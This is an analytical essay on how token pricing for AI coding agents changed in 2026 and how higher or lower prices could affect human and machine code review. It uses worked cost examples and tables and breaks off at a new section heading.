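To save reviewers' time, a firm has to let some changes through on the machine's approval alone. The best candidates are changes that have a written purpose, would show any faults quickly, and are easy to undo. At the online shop, these might include corrections to help pages, layout changes, and routine updates to well-tested libraries. Many small bug fixes would qualify too, if a test reproduces the original bug. For these changes, a machine reviewer only has to be roughly as good as the hurried human review it replaces.

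The rewrite of the payment logic would not qualify, nor would code that controls logins or stores customers' addresses, because faults there can do serious harm before anyone notices them. Machine review is still worthwhile for such code, alongside a human reviewer who knows the system.

Size is a poor way to sort changes, since a single line would have broken Anthropic's login system. Copilot's restriction by file is better, because a team can exclude the directories that handle money or passwords. It can still fail when a harmless-looking file affects a sensitive one, like the price file whose column order the warehouse program depends on. Whoever writes the list of excluded directories therefore needs to know the system well and keep the list up to date.

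Even a machine reviewer that caught every coding error would not serve some purposes of review, such as finding out what the change should do. An agent can compare code with a written request, but if the request is ambiguous, somebody with authority over the product has to choose what it means. That person needn't read the code, and a tool like TiCoder could help them choose without a full review.

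Accountability is another problem. Copilot can approve a change, but if the change fails, people still have to repair it at night, explain it to customers and risk losing a bonus. A named owner can answer for a change that only a machine has approved. Owners who have neither written nor read the code can't judge the risk for themselves, though, and will depend on the firm's evidence about how often the machine is wrong.

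Shared understanding is the hardest of these to replace. Monperrus is right that an agent can explain a change more fully than most colleagues would, and at any time. But people learn from an explanation only if they read it, and review gave them a reason to because they had to decide whether to approve the change. He concedes that teams would lose informal conversations through which people pick up unwritten knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring instead. Both take time from the experienced people whom machine review was meant to free. If a firm uses all the time it saves to produce more changes, after a few years it may have nobody who knows the payment code well enough to review the changes it still wants a person to check.

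## How coding agents are priced and who has borne the cost

Many developers first used coding agents on plans with a fixed monthly price, and suppliers absorbed part of the cost of heavy use. By late 2026, the largest suppliers were charging many business customers by the token. Token prices have fallen, but firms typically spend more per developer than they did in 2025.

### Why flat rates suited autocomplete but not agents

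A supplier can safely offer a flat-rate plan if even the heaviest user costs little to serve. Autocomplete meets this condition because each suggestion is short and a person can type for only so many hours a day. GitHub still doesn't meter autocomplete on paid Copilot plans.

Agents have no such natural limit, since a developer can start several and leave them running. Even two requests to the same model can differ greatly in cost. Cursor (2025) said it dropped fixed prices per request from its team plan because a hard prompt could use ten times as many tokens as a simple one. Under the fixed prices, customers paid the same for a quick question about syntax as for a whole pull request, despite the difference in cost.

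Token use varies even more between users than between requests. Hollick reports in *The asymmetry of token consumption* that the top 10% of Cursor's users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. The average user in that group consumed roughly 17 times as many tokens as the average user outside it.

Suppose 100 customers each pay $20 a month and cost $2,000 to serve in total, so the supplier breaks even. If ten of them account for two-thirds of the cost, each of the ten costs $133 to serve. The other 90 cost about $7 each, and their payments cover the difference. If the ten heavy users then double their use, the total cost rises to $3,333, and the supplier would have to charge everyone $33 to break even. At that price, many light users would save money by paying by the token instead, and as they left, the supplier would have to raise the price further for the remaining customers.

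### What the suppliers changed in 2026

GitHub made the clearest change in pricing. Copilot used to count "premium requests", regardless of how long each task was. On 1 June 2026 it switched to credits, which it deducts at each model's list price. This is the published price per token for using the model through its API (the interface other software uses to call it). GitHub added spending limits for individual users at the same time (GitHub, 2026).

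Seat prices stayed the same. A $19 Business seat now includes $19 of credits a month, which a company can pool among its staff, and GitHub raised that to $30 from June to August to ease the change. People who ran out of premium requests could previously carry on with a cheaper model, but those who run out of credits now have to stop unless their company pays for more. Individuals on annual plans kept premium requests until their plans expired, but GitHub made some models use up more requests each time.

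Copilot's code review on private codebases uses both credits and minutes on GitHub Actions, the service whose computers run the review. GitHub charges for those minutes once customers have used up the ones included in their plans (GitHub, 2026).

OpenAI has made a similar change for Codex. An older price list set an average number of credits for each message or reviewed pull request, but by late 2026 only a small group of enterprise customers still used it. Most other customers on credit plans pay by the token, according to OpenAI. In April, OpenAI introduced seats that give access only to Codex (OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*). These seats include no usage allowance, so the customer pays for every token. Ordinary Business seats still include an allowance, and a Premium seat, at $100 to $125 a month, includes five times as much (OpenAI's *Managing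 billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*).

Anthropic has moved furthest toward usage-based pricing with its largest customers. On new Enterprise contracts, the seat fee covers access but no tokens, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* The company charges list price for all usage. Firms with older seats that include a usage allowance will move to this system when they renew.

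Anthropic's individual and Team plans still have usage allowances. Anthropic planned to narrow them from 15 June so that they no longer covered automated use, such as scripts and other companies' apps. The Decoder reported that such use would instead draw on a separate monthly credit at full list price. Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start, and it has not taken effect. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans, but automated use through a subscription login still counted against the ordinary limits (Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026)). Anthropic does restrict use of Fable, its most advanced generally available model. In November, according to Anthropic, Pro subscribers had to pay extra for it, and Max and Ultra subscribers could use only half their weekly limits on it.

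Cursor had already moved its team plan to list prices in 2025, with $20 of use included and a small surcharge per token. In 2026 it partly reversed this. *Improvements to Teams Pricing* (2026) announced a second allowance, reserved for Cursor's own models and its automatic model selection, and a Premium seat with five times the use of a Standard seat at three times the price. Cursor expects the second allowance to cover a month of heavy agent use for 99% of Premium users. But customers can't easily tell what they are buying. When fan.zhang asked on Cursor's forum how many dollars of other companies' models a team seat covers (*How much third-party API allowance does the Team plan include?*), the reply was that Cursor doesn't quote an amount for team plans.

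Smaller products have followed. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, now charges for tools it used to give away, including its code reviewer, because they are "genuinely expensive to run".

Metered prices make suppliers easier to compare. Vaughan (2026), in *The June 2026 Coding Agent Billing Reset*, points out that a firm with both Copilot and Codex can now directly compare what a task costs on each.

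### Whether customers have been getting a subsidy

People who call AI plans subsidised may mean any of four things:

- A plan includes more use than its price would buy at list price.
- The list price is lower than the cost of running the model.
- Revenue covers the cost of running the model but not of training it.
- The company as a whole loses money.

Plans that sell usage below list price are well documented. Copilot's $39 plan includes $70 of credits a month, and its $100 plan includes $200. GitHub calls the extra amount a "flex allotment" and says it may vary as the economics of AI change, so customers can't count on keeping it. Customers get a discount only if they use more in credits than they pay for the plan. Unused credits expire at the end of the month, so someone who pays $100 and uses $60 of credits has paid more than list price.

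A supplier can sell tokens at a discount and still make money. Suppose a customer pays $100 and uses $200 of tokens at list price. If running the model costs 30% of list price, the supplier spends $60 and makes $40, but at 70% it spends $140 and loses $40. The Decoder called Anthropic's subscription limits "heavily subsidized", which could be true relative to list price whether or not Anthropic loses money on them.

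The best evidence of a real subsidy is GitHub's explanation of its change. GitHub said it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost" of agent sessions (inference is the work of running a model). That means some customers were paying less than it cost to serve them. GitHub was justifying an unpopular kind of change and gave no figures, but the statement is plausible because some agent sessions use far more tokens than others. It doesn't show whether lighter users or GitHub's owner, Microsoft, made up the difference.

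GitHub's losses are weak evidence of whether list prices cover the cost of running models. Copilot offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of GitHub's cost is presumably what those companies charge. GitHub could lose money on a heavy user while Anthropic made a profit on the same tokens. To show that list prices are too low, one would need to know what the model companies spend on chips and electricity and how busy they keep their machines, neither of which can be worked out from a price list.

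Suppliers also have to pay for training. Suppose a model costs $1.5 billion to train and $2 billion to run, and brings in $3 billion over its life. Tokens sell for more than they cost to produce, but the model still loses $500 million. Customers are subsidized only if training counts as a cost of serving them. The supplier can still gain by selling another token, because it has already paid for the training, but it can't keep training new models on those terms without outside money.

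A company's overall losses are weaker evidence still. They also reflect spending on research for future models, salaries, and free chatbots unrelated to code. An AI company could lose billions while making money on every coding customer, and a profitable company like Microsoft can afford to lose money on a coding product for years.

There is good evidence of discounts, and GitHub has said that it used to serve some customers below cost, but this doesn't establish whether model companies sell tokens at a loss. If only the plans were too cheap, the move to metered billing has already fixed much of the problem for suppliers, but if list prices are too low as well, metered customers could face another increase.

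### Why tokens get cheaper and bills get bigger

The price of a token, the price of a given level of ability and the amount spent per developer can move in different directions. OpenAI's prices from late November 2026 show the price of a token falling. Sol and Astra in the table are its two most expensive general ranges, and Astra is the more expensive of the two. The last column uses an example task with 2 million tokens of cached input, 100,000 of new input and 10,000 of output, which is close to the mix that Vartziotis and colleagues measured in one engineer's work.

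| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (promotional price) | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $1.40 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.70 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $3.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $2.00 |

Within each line, the example task gets cheaper with every newer model in the table. But not every new version is cheaper. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Sol as for GPT-6.1 Sol, which the table omits. Cuts in the price of cached input matter most for agents, because they reread so much. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol has the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Sol, but the example task costs 29% less on it. A firm can still pay more if it moves up a line, as the task costs 43% more on GPT-6.2 Astra than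 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The price of a given level of ability is the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard with the cheapest model that can do it, including the cost of failed attempts. A model that costs $0.50 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $1.00 per success on average. A model that costs $0.80 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs about $0.89 per success, so it is cheaper even before counting the time people spend finding failures.

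This price has almost certainly fallen. If GPT-6.2 Sol is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, as one would expect of a successor, the cost of that level of ability on the example task has dropped by at least 64%. Cursor also says its Composer 2.5 model matches the best models at a fraction of their cost, though it bases this on its own benchmark. It is harder to establish how fast the price is falling, because that depends on the tasks and on how many attempts each model needs.

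Spending per developer has risen. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day, or about $50 to $60 a month. The averages are now $13 per active day and $150 to $250 a month, about double the earlier daily figure and three to four times the monthly one. Dividing the monthly figures by the daily ones suggests that developers went from using it about nine days a month to about 15, although Anthropic may have counted days differently each time. OpenAI gives a similar average for Codex, $100 to $200 per developer per month.

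Some people spend far more. Jellyfish's *The State of AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company saw its first user whose tokens for the month cost more than a junior developer's pay.

An equation from Uber, which has published a detailed account of its AI costs, helps explain how bills can rise while prices fall:

total cost = number of users × sessions each × instructions in a session × model requests for each instruction × tokens in a request × token price

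Spending per developer can rise even if the price per token falls. An agent may make many requests to the model to carry out one instruction, and both the number of requests and their length can grow. Suppose the price per token halves, but a developer starts twice as many sessions, and the agent makes 50% more requests per instruction, with 50% more tokens in each request. Spending per developer is then 0.5 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times what it was.

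Lower prices and better models are part of why the other terms grow. Once agents could do more than fix small bugs, developers began giving them migrations that take all afternoon, and in a longer session the agent rereads more text at every step. Developers may also run several agents together. Anthropic says that teams of Claude Code agents use about seven times as many tokens as a normal session when the agents plan their work before acting. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch report, says that token use soared across companies after new models and better developer tools came out, even though tokens were getting cheaper.

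### How buyers reacted

Uber is the best-known firm to underestimate its AI bill. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already" (Bratton, 2026, *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*). The budget was meant to cover AI for the whole year, but sources disagree on how long it lasted. Fortune (2026) says four months, while Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, says it was gone in the first quarter.

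Uber had encouraged this use with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by how much they used AI tools. The overspending may only mean that the budget was too small, but Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, told an interviewer in May that he couldn't yet connect the rising use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers.

By June, Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, so someone with two tools could spend $3,000 (Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026)). The $1,500 limit is far above average spending on Claude Code and probably affects only the heaviest users.

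Uber now also sends simple tasks to cheaper models and has experimented with open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Engineers can see the running cost of a session as they work. The company limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even when the model can handle a million, which keeps agents from reprocessing ever longer conversations.

Uber also extended the cache, which stores the conversation so far, from five minutes to an hour. Engineers often paused for longer than five minutes, and when they came back the model had to process the whole conversation again at up to ten times the cached price. On Anthropic's subscriptions the cache already lasts an hour, but for customers who pay by the token the default is five minutes. Storing text for longer can cost more, so an hour isn't always the better choice, and these customers have to work out for themselves which to use.

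In August Uber reported that weekly requests to agents had grown 9.4-fold since February, while total spending had been roughly stable since April. But Uber's chart shows higher spending in August than in February, so the cost per request has not fallen by a factor of nine. With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests was down almost 34% from its peak. If that had been the only saving, 9.4 times as many requests would still have cost about six times as much. Cheaper models and the increase in spending before April probably each account for some of the remaining difference.

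Most of the growth also came from new users. The number of people using agents each week, including staff who aren't engineers, rose sevenfold, while requests per person rose by only about a third. Uber's figures are good evidence that a large firm can stop its total bill from rising while use grows. They don't show what happened to spending per engineer, or whether the extra use improved the company's software.

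Other large firms have set caps too, and suppliers now provide tools for doing so. OpenAI lets enterprise customers set monthly limits for each user (OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*). Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise consumption guide* describes limits for individuals and groups, shared budgets, and controls on which models people can use and how much reasoning the models do. But suppliers that charge by the token also gain when customers raise their limits. Anthropic's usage page counts the "member-days lost" to spending limits, and its guide advises firms to raise a group's limit if the group is doing high-value work. That advice can be sensible, but a buyer should check the value of the work independently.

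Choosing cheaper models may save more than capping use. Cursor found that the cost of an agent request varied nearly ninefold between model families, and the cost per accepted line of code varied about sevenfold. Accepted lines are a poor measure of useful work, and developers may give the expensive models harder jobs. Still, differences this large mean a firm can save a lot by keeping its best model for the tasks that need it.

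A uniform cap can also cost more than it saves. According to Jellyfish data cited by InternetUA, the heaviest users produce twice as much as others at ten times the token cost. If an ordinary developer uses $200 of tokens a month, a heavy user spends $2,000, so the extra output costs $1,800. That is much less than the cost of hiring a second developer, provided that the output is finished, useful software and that the tokens caused the difference. The heaviest users may instead produce more because they are good developers who also like agents, and their extra pull requests still need review.

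### Gartner's forecast

In June 2026 the consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that AI coding costs would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. Its announcement gives no figure for either, so the prediction is hard to check. It depends on suppliers continuing to move from per-seat to metered billing, light users becoming regular ones, firms not controlling how agents use tokens, and model providers raising prices to pay for infrastructure and become profitable.

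The move to metered billing is well under way, and the rise in average spending on Claude Code fits the assumption about light users. The assumption about prices has less support so far. In OpenAI's Sol and Astra lines, prices have fallen or stayed level with each new model, though this evidence covers only a few months at one supplier, and prices could still rise. Uber has also shown that firms can control their use of coding agents, partly by sending simple work to cheaper models, as Gartner itself recommends.

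The forecast would require very fast growth. At $200 a month, a developer's tokens cost $2,400 a year. To reach an example salary of $120,000, spending would have to rise 50-fold, or about sevenfold in each of the next two years. Claude Code's average monthly cost grew roughly 3.6-fold between mid-2025 and 2026. If spending kept growing 3.6-fold a year, it would reach about $31,000 a year after two years, more than some developers earn in lower-wage countries but only about a quarter of the example salary. Gartner could be right if firms start running many agents around the clock for each developer, but most of the bill might then be for work that no developer started, and cost per developer would no longer be a very useful measure.

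## What dearer or cheaper tokens would do to review

A firm has already paid for the tokens used to write a change by the time the change is ready for review, so their price is no reason to check it more or less carefully. Token prices can still affect review indirectly, through the number and quality of changes that reach reviewers, the cost of machine review, and the money left for reviewers' salaries. Some of these effects work against each other, and no study appears to have measured the overall result. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues point out that earlier research on machine review mostly reports its accuracy and adoption, not its cost. Any estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how firms would respond.

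### How many changes arrive

A hypothetical team has 100 hours a week for review, enough for 133 reviews at 45 minutes each. It receives 200 changes a week, so 67 go unreviewed. The price of tokens then rises tenfold.

The number of changes that still arrive depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, a tenfold price gives

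changes per week = 200 × 10^elasticity

The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which 5% of changes contain a serious defect and a human reviewer catches 60% of those.

| | Changes | Reviewed | Not reviewed | Serious defects that reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 200 | 133 | 67 | 6.0 |
| Tenfold price, elasticity −0.3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Tenfold price, elasticity −0.1 | 159 | 133 | 26 | 3.9 |

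With an elasticity of −0.3, the team reviews everything and has 25 hours to spare. It could use them for more careful reviews, or its manager could move people back to coding. The Jellyfish firms moved labour into review as pull requests multiplied, and could move it out again.

The spare time may also be smaller than it looks, because teams drop their least valuable tasks first when prices rise. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* (2026), by Pike, a start-up co-founder, describes agents that automatically fixed style warnings, merge conflicts and outdated dependencies. Many such changes are quick to review. If a team gives them up and the remaining 100 changes take an average of an hour each to review, the team needs all of its 100 hours.

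The available estimates of elasticity don't measure pull requests. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. They compared daily prices among suppliers running the same open-weight model and estimated an elasticity of −1.11. At that elasticity, the team would be left with only about 16 of its 200 changes. But the estimate includes customers who switch to another supplier, and switching wouldn't help if every supplier raised its price. The researchers think the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller, at least in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic. Firms with important tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists look for cheap models.

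The number of changes probably responds even less to token prices than the number of tokens does. Tokens are only part of the cost of generating a change. If a change takes $5 of tokens and $45 of a developer's time, a tenfold rise in token prices would raise its total cost from $50 to $95. Teams can also use fewer tokens for each change. When Pike's start-up discovered that it was spending $10,000 a week on coding agents, it cut this sharply within a couple of days and kept most of its pace. One problem was that its cloud agents had been pushing unfinished work to GitHub about ten times as often as sessions run by people, and each push set off more automated checks.

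This start-up is only one example, and it was reacting to a large bill, not a price rise. Still, its experience suggests firms would cut waste before they cut the number of changes. If so, an elasticity of −0.1 is more realistic than −0.3 for a moderate price rise, and reviewers would get only limited relief.

### What agents do on a tighter budget

If firms respond to higher prices by limiting agents' budgets, the agents' code changes may get worse. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits on small open-weight models. Each agent received a short, faulty program and submitted repairs, learning after each attempt only how many hidden tests the repair had passed. On the main set of 136 tasks, agents without a tight limit solved 73.5%. A cap that allowed about two attempts reduced this to 53.5%, but also cut tokens per solved task from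 13,720 to 1,179.

As a rough illustration, if token prices rose tenfold, a firm could impose this cap and pay slightly less per solved task than before the rise, but it would solve about 27% fewer tasks. Much of the saving probably came from stopping hopeless runs, since a quarter of uncapped runs continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. Telling the agent its budget helped no more than adding an unrelated sentence of similar length to its instructions.

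The effect on reviewers depends on the firm's tests. In the experiment, the tests identified every failed repair, so a firm with tests that good would get fewer changes rather than worse ones. Where tests miss more failures, an agent that runs out of budget may leave something that looks finished. The tests that agents write themselves could also get worse. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gave three coding agents either one minute or ten to write tests. With one minute, an average of 10.5% of the Java tests and 5.5% of the Python tests ran successfully, compared with more than 90% in both languages with ten. The limit was on time rather than tokens, and one minute is very short, but the result suggests that agents need a chance to run and repair their tests.

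A team with a smaller budget can still check the steps that matter most. In a preliminary experiment, *SWE-VERIFIER* had a model check only 4% of a coding agent's steps. The agent solved 76.6% of its tasks, compared with 76.0% when the model checked every step. Selective checking cost 1.29 times as much as running the agent with no checks, while checking every step cost 2.32 times as much.

Firms could also switch to cheaper models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied developers who lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after three days and later regained it. During the suspension, most of their pull requests named Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. The share of pull requests merged barely changed, with an estimated benefit from Fable 5 of 2.7 percentage points (range −2.6 to +8.0). This is mildly reassuring about switching, but around 70% of the pull requests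 were in the developers' own repositories, where they can often merge their own work. A steady merge rate there doesn't show that the code was equally good.

Developers may also judge finished work partly by what its tokens cost, even though that money is already spent. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and watched another 14 at work. One of the 14 accepted code he doubted because "if I abandon this output, all the tokens will be wasted", and planned to fix any bugs later. This is the sunk-cost fallacy, and higher prices would make it more tempting. Another participant's team used cheaper models for routine work and saved an expensive one for thorough verification, which is a much better response to high prices. These are individual accounts, so they don't show which response is more common.

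In the 200-change illustration, quality would have to fall a lot to cancel the benefit of fewer changes. With an elasticity of −0.3, the share of changes with a serious defect would have to triple, from 5% to 15%, for as many defects to reach users as did before the price rise. With an elasticity of −0.1, it would only have to reach 7.6%.

### What machine review costs

Machine review also uses tokens, so a price rise makes it more expensive to check changes as well as to produce them. Suppose a machine reviewer catches 40% of serious defects and is the only check. With a 5% chance of a $4,000 defect, it prevents 0.4 × 5% × $4,000 = $80 of losses per change. The table shows what the firm gains per change after paying for a review:

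| The only check on the change | Firm bears the whole loss | Firm bears half the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Machine review at $5 | $75 | $35 |
| Machine review at $50 | $30 | −$10 |
| Machine review at $100 | −$20 | −$60 |
| Human review at $75 | $45 | −$15 |

Machine review is still worth buying if its cost rises from $5 to $50, but not if it rises to $100. A firm that bears only half the loss would drop machine review at $50. Human review would also cost that firm more than it saves, so the firm would merge the change without any review.

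A firm that bears the whole loss might replace one kind of review with the other. At $5, machine review alone benefits the firm more than human review alone. Adding a human reviewer afterwards would cost $75 and, if the two reviewers' errors were independent, prevent another $72 of losses. At $50, human review alone becomes the best choice. Higher token prices could therefore send some work back to people, if they have time for it. With an elasticity of −0.1, the team would still want machine review for the 26 changes that its reviewers can't reach.

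Real prices vary so much that a tenfold rise would affect some services far more than others. The cheapest reviews at Copilot's Balanced level would go from $0.25 to $2.50, still a bargain for this change. Anthropic's in-depth reviews, which cost $15–$25, would cost $150–$250 and make sense only for code that could do much more damage.

The cost of a review can also change when token prices don't. About three weeks after metered billing began, GitHub's *Copilot code review analysis depth and efficiency updates* (2026) announced that better tools for exploring files had made reviews significantly more cost-efficient. From 28 September, GitHub (2026) changed the default review level from Lite to Balanced, for which both ends of the estimated price range are five times as high. Customers who didn't want to pay more had to select Lite themselves. The new default may well catch more faults, but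 it could also have raised a firm's review bill even if its number of pull requests stayed the same.

With metered billing, a firm can also run out of money for machine review. When Copilot reviews are charged to an individual's budget, GitHub blocks further reviews once that budget is gone. Developers who use agents heavily are the most likely to reach the limit, and they probably also submit the most changes. Unless the firm relies on Copilot's approval, their changes can still be merged without a Copilot review. A firm can bill reviews to the organisation so that a developer's own spending doesn't block their reviews, but the organisation's budget can also run out.

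Codacy's *GitHub Copilot Code Review used to be included* objects that machine review has no protected share of a company's pooled credits, so it competes for them with every chat and agent run. Tenki argues that people who pay for each review stop running reviews where they cost the most. Both companies sell competing products, and neither argument is based on measurements of what customers did. If Tenki is right, firms would be saving money in the wrong place, because large changes need more tokens to review and are also where Anthropic's reviewer most often found something.

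### One budget for tokens and reviewers

When demand is inelastic, higher prices reduce use but increase the bill. Suppose the team's 200 changes each use $5 of tokens, or $1,000 a week in total. If token prices rise tenfold and the elasticity of demand is −0.3, the team makes 100 changes at $50 each and pays $5,000. If the extra $4,000 comes out of the review budget and review costs $100 an hour, the team loses 40 of its 100 review hours and can review only 80 of the 100 changes.

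With an elasticity of −0.1, the bill rises to about $7,900. If the team pays it from the same budget, about 31 review hours remain. The team could then review 41 of its 159 changes, leaving 118 unreviewed, compared with 67 before the price rise. Higher token prices could therefore reduce human review even though there are fewer changes to review.

This case is deliberately harsh because a firm doesn't have to take the money from reviewers. Uber capped tokens and sent simple work to cheaper models, and Pike's start-up cut its use of agents after noticing that $10,000 a week could pay for "a pretty good engineer". Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at the Jellyfish firms, though their estimate for engineers was imprecise. There is good evidence that firms compare token bills with salaries, but not that they have cut review to pay for tokens.

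The risk is greatest where one manager controls the budgets for both agents and review and has to stay within a fixed total. Spending less on agents reduces the number of features right away, while spending less on review may not cause visible problems for months.

### Three ways prices could go

The next table extends the example to other prices. The team still has time for 133 human reviews, and machine review starts at $5. The ranges come from elasticities of −0.1 and −0.3.

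| Token price | Changes a week | Without human review | Price of machine review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 200 | 67 | $5 |
| Doubles | 162 to 187 | 29 to 54 | $10 |
| Rises tenfold | 100 to 159 | 0 to 26 | $50 |
| Falls to a tenth | 252 to 399 | 119 to 266 | $0.50 |

If suppliers keep selling some use below cost, changes will keep arriving faster than people can review them, and the number could grow as agents improve. Machine review will stay cheap enough to use on everything. Few people publicly argue that the subsidies will last. Sebastian Baltes, a professor of software engineering interviewed in LeadDev's *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026), thinks people used to assume that efficiency gains would make token use less of a problem. He now sees the opposite happening.

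The 2026 billing changes also count against this scenario. GitHub called its old pricing "no longer sustainable", and its extra credits for business customers lasted only from June to August. Some discounts remain, particularly on individual plans. But a supplier that charges too little may have to restrict use. In spring 2026 GitHub temporarily tightened Copilot's individual plans and stopped letting new business customers sign up online, saying these measures were meant to protect reliability. It said one purpose of metered billing was to reduce the need for limits on heavy users. Such limits reduce the number of changes much as a high price would, but they apply equally to valuable and pointless tasks.

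**If token prices rose to cover costs,** fewer code changes would arrive for review, and human reviewers would catch up at least partly unless the firm cut their hours to pay for tokens. Firms would use machine review more selectively, and those that bear little of the loss from defects might drop it. Gartner's forecast assumes that model providers will raise prices. Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia, a professor at Central European University, argues more narrowly to LeadDev that suppliers aren't raising prices arbitrarily, because a coding tool used far more tokens in April 2026 than it had in January.

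Metered billing fits this scenario, but it differs from a higher list price. It raises the price of one more task from zero for flat-rate customers, so a constant elasticity can't describe the change. It may affect the heaviest users abruptly. *Combien coûte l'IA ?* reports that some Copilot users said they had used up a month's credits in a day. But at Uber, requests to agents kept growing after the company introduced caps, so paying by the token doesn't necessarily reduce the volume of work.

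GitHub's switch could provide an imperfect test of how prices affect review. A researcher could compare monthly individual subscribers, who switched on 1 June, with annual ones, who hadn't yet, and measure how often each group's pull requests received human and machine reviews before and after that date. But GitHub in effect tightened the annual plans on the same day, which would make any difference between the groups harder to attribute to the switch. The comparison would also provide little evidence about companies, because their plans all changed at once.

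**Cheap open-weight models push prices down.** This would put the most pressure on human reviewers. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the number of changes that go without human review would rise from 67 a week to between 119 and 266. Machine review would cost almost nothing, so the team could run it on every change, perhaps with several models. Miklós Koren, an economist at Central European University, told LeadDev that he expects running models locally to become more important. A firm that has bought its own hardware pays little for each extra task until that hardware reaches capacity, so its developers would have much the same incentives as on a flat-rate plan.

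Low prices alone haven't won most customers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. Benchmarks may miss differences that matter to buyers. Pike warns that a cheap model given too hard a task can work on it for a long time and then submit a confident but incorrect pull request, which wastes the reviewer's time as well as the tokens.

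*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the price of the cheapest class of models halves about every 1.1 years, but finds no clear decline for the most advanced class. At that rate, the price of the cheapest class would fall to a tenth of its current level in about three and a half years. A firm could therefore pay much less for tokens on routine changes while still paying high prices for its hardest work.

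Metered billing helps cheap models because customers can see what each task costs. But according to GitHub, customers can't choose the model that Copilot uses for code review. A firm that moves its coding to a cheap open-weight model would have to use a different review tool to get the same saving on review.

Cheaper tokens may also lead to bigger jobs rather than more of them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while prices fell relative to quality. The paper couldn't establish that lower prices caused the increase, and people also give more complex work to more capable models. If code changes get larger, 100 hours of review will cover fewer than 133 of them.

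### Cost per merged pull request

As token bills grow, managers want to know what the money buys. Hale (2026) reports in *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'* that companies often can't see how much AI coding costs them. According to Bhati, GitHub now has a dashboard that shows a firm's spending on credits alongside its number of pull requests, which is enough to calculate a cost per pull request. Bhati lists cost per merged pull request as one of several measures that researchers should compare.

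This figure is better than a token count because it gets worse when an agent runs all night and produces nothing. But a team can also improve it by reviewing less. Suppose two teams each merge 100 changes, and five of each team's changes have a serious defect before review. One team reviews every change and fixes three of the defects before merging. The other team merges all its changes without review.

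| | Reviews every change | Reviews none |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $500 | $500 |
| Human review | $7,500 | $0 |
| Cost per merged pull request | $80 | $5 |
| Damage from defects that reach users | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost per merged pull request, including damage | $160 | $205 |

The team that reviews nothing looks 16 times as efficient until the firm counts the damage.

Leaving salaries out of the measure doesn't solve the problem. If the firm counts only tokens, both teams spend $5 per merged pull request. But if a careful reviewer rejects 20 of the 100 changes, the figure rises to $6.25, because the tokens for the rejected changes still count. If the reviewer also sends changes back to the agent, the extra tokens raise it further. A developer can also halve the figure by splitting every pull request in two. That might help human reviewers, who do better with small changes, but it wouldn't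 make the software cheaper to produce.

Bhati proposes counting "production-qualified changes" instead. A change counts only after it has passed every check the firm requires for that type of change, such as tests, security scans and human approval. This removes the reward for merging a change that skipped a required check, but a one-minute approval still counts as much as a careful one. A manager could also improve the figure by requiring fewer checks.

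Another of Bhati's measures divides the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework by the cost of generating the changes. This ratio falls when token prices rise, even if the reviewer does exactly the same work. If a change takes $5 of tokens and $75 of human review, with no other costs, the ratio is 15. If token prices rise tenfold, it drops to 1.5, and a manager would be wrong to read the drop as a sign of efficient checking. Bhati warns that a low ratio can be dangerous when it comes from skipped tests or careless approvals, and recommends cutting the cost of checking only while holding reliability constant.

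To do that, a firm has to include the cost of failures, which often isn't known until later. It could keep each month's figure provisional for 90 days and add the cost of repairs, refunds and outages as they appear. That would include the cost of many faults that break a checkout, but not of a leak of customers' addresses that nobody traces back to the shop.

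## How concentration among suppliers could change review

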